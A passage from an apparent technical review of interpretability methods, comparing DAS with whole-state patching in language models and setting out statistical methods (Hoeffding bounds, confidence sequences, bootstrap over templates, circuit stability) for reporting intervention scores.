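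Much of the excess inside the network involves attention. In one film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 had an effect of $0.09T$, while patching the DAS direction there had an effect of $0.86T$. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the DAS patch with all later attention weights held at their values from the base run, its effect fell to $0.09T$. How much an attention head reads from a position depends on a score computed from the vector there. A learned direction can raise this score where copying the whole state would leave it low. Attention from the last word to the verb then becomes much stronger than it is on either sentence without a patch.

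Across all sites, freezing attention removed 58% of DAS's summed excess over whole-state patching, but only 10% of the summed effect of whole-state patching itself. These effects resemble the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues described, and they occurred in unmodified models. They don't require an unusually large edit, because a patch along one direction never moves the state further than copying the whole state.

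### What remains of published results

Tanyel and Ayvaz divided CausalGym's published scores by those of whole-state patching. The ratio for DAS was above 1 in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size. For the other six methods, it was above 1 in 112 of 1,740 entries.

They also found an error in the released code, which swaps the token positions of the base and source sentences. The swap matters on 19 of 29 tasks, where it made the code read the wrong token for 12% to 100% of training pairs. They corrected it and reran these tasks on the five smallest models. The score for the difference-in-means method rose from 0.58–0.78 of the whole-state score to 0.96–0.98, and the probes reached 0.96–1.00. The published ranking therefore understates both methods on these tasks. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as whole-state patching.

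DAS's lead did not come from intervening at better places. CausalGym takes each method's best part of the sentence at each layer, so the places can differ between methods. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore measured whole-state patching at the places where DAS did best, and found about the same effect as at whole-state patching's own best places. The whole lead was thus excess over whole-state patching at the same places. The published control scores are consistent with this. After subtracting the score on arbitrary labels, DAS did better than whole-state patching on the typical task only in the two smallest models.

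Whole-state patching better supports the main finding that Arora and colleagues drew from DAS. One of their tasks uses sentences that begin with "No farmer that" or "The farmer that", which later call for "any" or "some". They concluded that in Pythia-1B the information moves from the opening word to "that", then to the auxiliary verb "has", and finally to the main verb. Whole-state patching has its largest effects along the same path. But at the opening word in layers 6 to 8, DAS gives $1.1T$ to $1.4T$, while whole-state patching gives at most $0.06T$. A researcher who relied on DAS alone would conclude that the model still uses the opening word at those layers.

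The 109.8% score for the sentiment direction is weak evidence that its true score is above 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code and got 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85% to 137%, which includes 100%. In six other models, the score ranged from 79% to 199%. Training also patched only the adjective, while the published score comes from patching every position, so training never directly optimized what the score measures.

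Accuracy benchmarks can miss the excess. Once copying the whole state gives the right word on every pair, a direction that moves the output twice as far can't score higher. At the readout, DAS exceeded $T$ in 1,103 cases, but it was significantly more accurate than copying the whole state in only about half of them.

However, a score above whole-state patching on RAVEL or MIB isn't always an excess. In all of Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks, the correct output after patching is the word that would be correct for the source input, so whole-state patching is the right reference. Some of MIB's multiple-choice tests require a patch to transfer the answer's position but not its letter. Whole-state patching transfers both, so a method that beats it on those tests may well have isolated the position.

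### A check to report beside a learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose three steps for any learned effect $e$:

1. Measure $G^*$ at the same site, with a confidence interval. At the readout, or when copying every position of a layer, it equals $T$.
2. Report the ratio $e/G^*$. If it is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective, and don't treat it as stronger evidence about the site.
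3. If $G^*$ is not clearly above zero but $e$ is, don't take $e$ as evidence that the network uses the site.

In each case, they also recommend measuring $e$ with attention frozen. The table shows the check applied to DAS in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The first four rows come from a film review ("I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it"), and the last comes from the sentence "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very". All effects are given as multiples of $T$.

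| Site | DAS effect, $e$ | $G^*$ | $e/G^*$ | $e$ with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | About 0 | – | 0.43 |

Ranked by the reference, "sweet" at layer 8 matters more than "cherished" at layer 10, which is the reverse of their order by $e$ alone. In the last row, DAS moves the output by half the total effect at a site where copying the whole state has no effect. Freezing attention hardly changes this, so attention explains much of the excess but not all of it. A ratio below 1, as in the first row, doesn't count against a method, because $G^*$ may include what the site contributes together with another part of the sentence.

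The check takes little compute. At one site, it needs no training and at most five patched runs for each test pair, plus some runs on the training pairs to choose the second part of the sentence for $G^*$.

### Limits of the reference

The first-order theory is accurate at the readout but much less accurate inside the network. At 4,894 sites, at least one DAS run exceeded the largest effect the theory allows, mostly through attention. The theory ranks sites by their excess only moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.62. The comparison with whole-state patching doesn't depend on the theory, since both effects were measured by running the model.

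Whole-state patching can exceed the total effect when it covers only part of a layer. In Pythia-410M, copying the adjective and verb positions at two middle layers moved the output by about $1.2T$. Such copying creates a mixture of base and source states that the model never reaches on a real sentence. $T$ is therefore not an upper bound at such sites, and $G$ partly reflects behavior that ordinary inputs don't produce.

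An intervention can have an effect of the right size even when it uses the wrong direction. In the copying network that Makelov and colleagues built to illustrate their illusion, patching along the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as copying the whole state. The ratio of the two effects is therefore 1, so the check doesn't detect the problem.

A ratio above 1 also doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. Suppose one direction of a vector adds 2 to the logit difference and another subtracts 1. Copying the whole state adds 1 and copying only the first direction adds 2, so the ratio is 2 even though the network uses that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that the rest of the network receives only the net effect. That is a good answer when measuring how much the site contributes to the output, but a poorer one when asking whether the site represents the concept. Their rebuilt agreement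 pairs show that such cancellation is not the usual cause of the excess at the readout, at least for the one confound they could isolate.

Inside the network, they tested only single directions, and they tested the 7- to 9-billion-parameter models on just three tasks. All the models were base models, not trained to follow instructions. The results concern patches between two runs, so the numbers don't carry over to steering or ablation. The paper is a recent preprint. They verified the first-order mathematics with a proof checker, but nobody else appears to have repeated the measurements or published a reply.

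## Statistical uncertainty in intervention scores

The uncertainty range around the re-run sentiment score was too wide to show whether the direction has more effect than copying the whole state, but most intervention scores are reported without one. Asiaee proposes a method for adding a range, Certified Interventional Fidelity, in which the first step is to state what the score is an average of.

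### The populations behind an average

IIA and clipped normalised recovery are both averages of a number between 0 and 1. If $Y(x, i)$ is the result of intervention $i$ on input $x$, the quantity that a researcher wants to know is

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; i \sim \Pi}\,[\,Y(x, i)\,]$$

where $D$ is the population of inputs and $\Pi$ the population of interventions. Changing either one changes the claim, even if the model and the formula stay the same.

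Asiaee demonstrates this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. One hidden layer has 512 neurons, and he makes smaller versions of the network that keep only some of them. To test whether a smaller network responds to interventions as the original does, he runs both on a base image and replaces the values of some of the kept neurons with their values from a source image. Each kept neuron has a fixed chance of being replaced, and the same neurons are replaced in both networks. The score, a form of IIA, is the share of tests in which the two networks predict the same digit.

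| Neurons kept | Score, 50% swapped | Score, 10% swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 256 with the most variable activations | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 256, after merging neurons with learned linear formulas | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| 256 at random | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| 128 with the most variable activations | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| 128, after merging | 0.48 | 0.96 |

Both columns describe the same networks. The best one agrees with the original on 99% of tests when each test swaps 10% of the neurons, and on 69% when each swaps half. Neither figure is definitive, because swapping half the neurons is a harsher test but also mixes two images in a way that may never occur on a real input. A low score on that test therefore doesn't necessarily count against the smaller network. With 128 neurons, merging is four points ahead of the other method at 10%, but the two are too close to separate at 50%.

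The choice of metric mattered more when Asiaee swapped more neurons. At 50%, one network scored 0.67 if he counted differing answers and 0.58 if he used a clipped KL divergence, and the uncertainty ranges did not overlap. The ranges overlapped when he swapped 20% or less. He recommends reporting results for both weak and strong interventions.

### How many tests a margin of error takes

For independent tests with scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that works however the scores are distributed. To have a probability of at least $1 - \delta$ that the measured average is within $\varepsilon$ of $\theta$, the researcher needs

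$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For a margin of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, so $n$ is $3.689/0.0008$, or about 4,600 tests. A margin of 1 point takes four times as many. With 500 tests, the margin is 6.1 points.

Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it allows for the most variable scores possible. When each test is either right or wrong, an exact binomial interval is usually narrower. If 495 of 500 patches give the counterfactual label, the binomial interval for the true IIA is about 97.7% to 99.7%, while Hoeffding's lower bound is only 92.9%.

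### Looking at the results early

Both intervals assume that the researcher fixed the sample size in advance. Someone who hopes to show an IIA above 90% may instead check after 500 tests, find the lower bound just below 90%, and run another 500. Each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. With ordinary 95% intervals, a researcher who checks at ten equally spaced points has about a 19% chance of seeing at least one interval that excludes the true value. If the researcher keeps testing and checking indefinitely, that chance approaches 100%.

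A confidence sequence repairs this. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average. The researcher can therefore look after every test and stop at any time. The simplest version divides the permitted error among all possible sample sizes:

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2} \qquad \text{margin}_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$$

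The shares $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$. After 4,611 tests, the margin is 4.8 points instead of 2. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 31,100 tests, nearly seven times as many.

Asiaee's second version adapts to how much the scores actually vary. For each candidate average $m$, imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets on whether the next score will be above or below $m$. After $n$ scores $Y_1, \ldots, Y_n$, the capital is

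$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \big(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - m)\big)$$

where the bet $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier scores. If $m$ is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The method therefore rules out every $m$ against which the gambler has reached 20.

Suppose every score is 1 and the gambler always bets 0.5, the most that Asiaee allows. Against $m = 0.9$, the capital grows by 5% per test and passes 20 after 62 tests. The simple sequence needs 889 tests to rule out 0.9 from the same scores.

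Asiaee checked the guarantee by looking at the interval after every ten tests and stopping as soon as it excluded a preset value. Over 500 repetitions at 95% confidence, the betting interval contained the true average 96.6% of the time, and the simple interval contained it every time.

### What the tests could certify

Asiaee counted how many tests each method needed before the lower bound passed a chosen threshold. The MNIST rows below use 10% swaps. The other rows use IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, scored by clipped recovery.

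| Claim | Simple sequence | Betting |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 256 most variable neurons, at least 90% | 1,141 | 64 |
| MNIST, 256 neurons after merging, at least 90% | 1,219 | 93 |
| MNIST, 256 neurons after merging, at least 95% | 9,849 | 342 |
| MNIST, 128 most variable neurons, at least 90% | over 10,000 | 4,725 |
| IOI, 13 heads, at least 90% | 1,875 | 102 |
| IOI, 13 heads, at least 95% | over 2,000 | 357 |

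He estimates that betting needs 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the simple sequence, which is very conservative. A researcher who fixed the sample size and used a binomial interval would also need far fewer tests than it does. The reduction from betting is smaller when the true score is close to the threshold, as in the fourth row, where the score was about 92%.

Some measured differences between methods were smaller than the simple sequence's margin. With 50% swaps, merging beat random selection by 3.3 points when Asiaee ran both on the same tests. The simple margin was 6.7 points, so the true difference could have been zero, but the betting margin was only 1.6 points, which ruled out zero. The IOI circuits had between 3 and 13 heads and recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the gap, a range too narrow to distinguish them with simple margins of 7 points. Even with betting margins of about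 half a point, the intervals for the circuits with 9, 11 and 13 heads overlap, so they are not evidence that the last four heads improve the score.

Three name mover heads alone recovered 96.4%. A narrow interval indicates that this figure is precise, but the figure measures only whether those heads are sufficient. Asiaee states that his method certifies a chosen score but can't show that the score captures the mechanism.

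### Searching for failures without biasing the score

A researcher who finds a few failures will want to test more interventions like them. Averaging those extra tests in with the rest makes the score too low. Asiaee's solution is to draw each intervention from a mixture,

$$q = (1 - \alpha)\,\Pi + \alpha\,\tilde{q}$$

where $\tilde{q}$ favours likely failures, and to multiply each result by $w = \Pi(i)/q(i)$. The researcher can update $\tilde{q}$ after every test, as long as they do so before seeing the next result. Because part of the mixture always comes from $\Pi$, no weight exceeds $1/(1-\alpha)$.

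Suppose 90% of the interventions in $\Pi$ are easy and fail 2% of the time, and 10% are hard and fail 50% of the time. The true failure rate is $0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 6.8\%$. If the researcher makes half the tests hard, the unweighted failure rate is 26%. To correct for this, each test is weighted by its type's share of $\Pi$ divided by that type's share of the tests, which is $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ for easy tests and $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ for hard ones. The weighted failure rate is $0.5 \times 1.8 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 6.8\%$, which equals the true rate.

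In Asiaee's experiments, a search guided by past failures did not reliably reach a verdict sooner than ordinary random sampling. To show that one poor network scored below 70%, random sampling took a median of 88 tests and the guided search took 118, although the search was faster in three of five repetitions. To show that a better network scored above 90%, random sampling took a median of 1,217 tests and the search took 3,800. The reason to use the search is therefore to see what the failures look like.

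### Seeds, near-copies and templates

All these intervals account for the random choice of inputs and interventions, but learned interventions also vary between training runs. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS on a sentiment task in Pythia-160m from three random starting directions, and after one pass through the data the effects were 1.47, 1.38 and 0.15 times the total effect. An interval computed from the third run's test pairs would be correct for that direction but badly misleading about what DAS can do. This case was unusual, since their runs mostly reached nearly the same direction, but nobody could have known that from one run.

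Test pairs are also less independent than their number suggests. In CausalGym, every test pair appears a second time with base and source exchanged. In six of Tanyel and Ayvaz's sentiment tasks, all the pairs came from 10 to 21 sentences. If pairs come in groups of $m$ and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ pairs carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

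independent ones. With 500 pairs in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, that is 91.

The usual remedy is a bootstrap over groups, which resamples whole groups with replacement, recomputes the score many times and uses the spread of the results to estimate the uncertainty. Tanyel and Ayvaz kept each pair in the same group as its mirror and discarded templates that differed from another only in punctuation, quotation marks or one word. They also tried grouping all pairs that share a sentence. Where that left enough groups for a bootstrap, DAS still exceeded the total effect in every case where it had before.

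An interval also can't account for templates that the test didn't use. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's sentiment tasks, the median DAS effect was 3.35 times the total effect when training and test reviews shared a template. For directions trained on film reviews and tested on another template, it was 0.83 times. A researcher who makes a claim about sentiment in general needs to test many templates and should compute the interval with the template as the sampling unit.

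### Choosing the best layer after looking

Suppose a patch has a true IIA of 80% in each of a model's 24 layers, and a researcher tests each layer on a separate set of 100 pairs. Each layer's score has a standard error of 4 points, so the highest of the 24 scores will be about 88% on average. An ordinary confidence interval around that score would often exclude the true value of 80%.

The simplest protection is to choose the layer on one set of pairs and score it on another, as AxBench does for steering strength. To report valid intervals for all $K$ layers at once, a researcher can use the Bonferroni correction, which replaces $\delta$ with $\delta/K$. With 24 layers, a margin of 2 points then requires about 8,600 tests per layer instead of 4,600.

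With thousands of sites, a Bonferroni correction becomes so strict that it can miss real effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead limited the expected share of false findings among the sites they flagged. In their main result, this correction reduced the number of sites where DAS beat whole-state patching only from 16,560 to 16,489. It had a larger effect on a weaker result, reducing the number of sites where DAS exceeded the largest effect allowed by their first-order theory from 5,872 to 4,894.

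Their range for the sentiment direction accounts for the selection of the best layer. It is so wide partly because each model had only 22 to 28 test prompts. They disclose that they chose this kind of range after seeing the first results for two models. The choice matters for one of them, Pythia-410M, where the direction scored 199% and the range includes 100% only because of a correction for small samples.

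### Circuits that change with the sample

Circuit discovery methods select on a much larger scale, because they score thousands of connections and keep a few. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much the resulting circuits depend on the data. They ran the discovery method on 100 bootstrap versions of each dataset and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index. This is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 connections each, with 14 in common, score $14/26 = 0.54$.

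Across GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, the average similarity between circuits found on bootstrap resamples was 0.56. Subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 scored 1.00, meaning every resample gave the same circuit. The lowest score, 0.33, came from the instruction-tuned Llama on a task that requires a later year than the one in the prompt. Newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts averaged 0.79 and 0.80. These higher averages are surprising because new data should vary at least as much as resampled data. The circuits in the bootstrap experiment also reproduced the model's outputs less well, so the experiments may differ in more than the sampling.

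Part of the instability comes from variation in each connection's score across inputs. In GPT-2, the exact effect of a connection typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean, which gives a standard error of about 5% of the mean over 100 independent inputs. Edge attribution patching, the faster gradient-based estimate, often had a standard deviation larger than its mean, which gives a standard error above 10% for the same number of inputs. Even a small error can move a connection across the cut-off and change the circuit.

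The researcher's settings mattered more than the sample. On the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, two settings of one method gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections that shared only three. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so comparing their error rates would not have revealed that they were different. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once on GPT-2, they obtained 330 circuits. Together, these circuits used 464 of the 32,491 possible connections, and only 44 connections appeared in at least half of them.

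They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap versions. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their bootstrap table, only the agreement task in GPT-2 passes. But the index counts every connection equally, so a circuit could fail because its unimportant connections vary, even if its core stays the same. They tested only edge attribution patching and its variants.

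### What to report

For a patch that swaps countries, as in the France and Japan example, a report with invented numbers might state:

- Inputs: 2,000 pairs of countries, drawn at random from 150 countries and 20 templates, none of them used in training.
- Interventions: an eight-dimensional DAS subspace, swapped at the country's last token after layer 10.
- Score: an IIA of 81%, with a 95% interval of 76% to 86% from a bootstrap over countries and templates. The researchers fixed the sample size in advance.
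- Seeds: five training runs, which scored 79%, 80%, 81%, 82% and 83%.
- Selection: the researchers compared 24 layers on 500 other pairs and chose layer 10 before running the final test.

Researchers who stop testing when the result looks clear need to report a confidence sequence instead of the ordinary interval. If they search for failures, they also need to give $\alpha$, describe how they chose the extra tests, and confirm that they reweighted the results.
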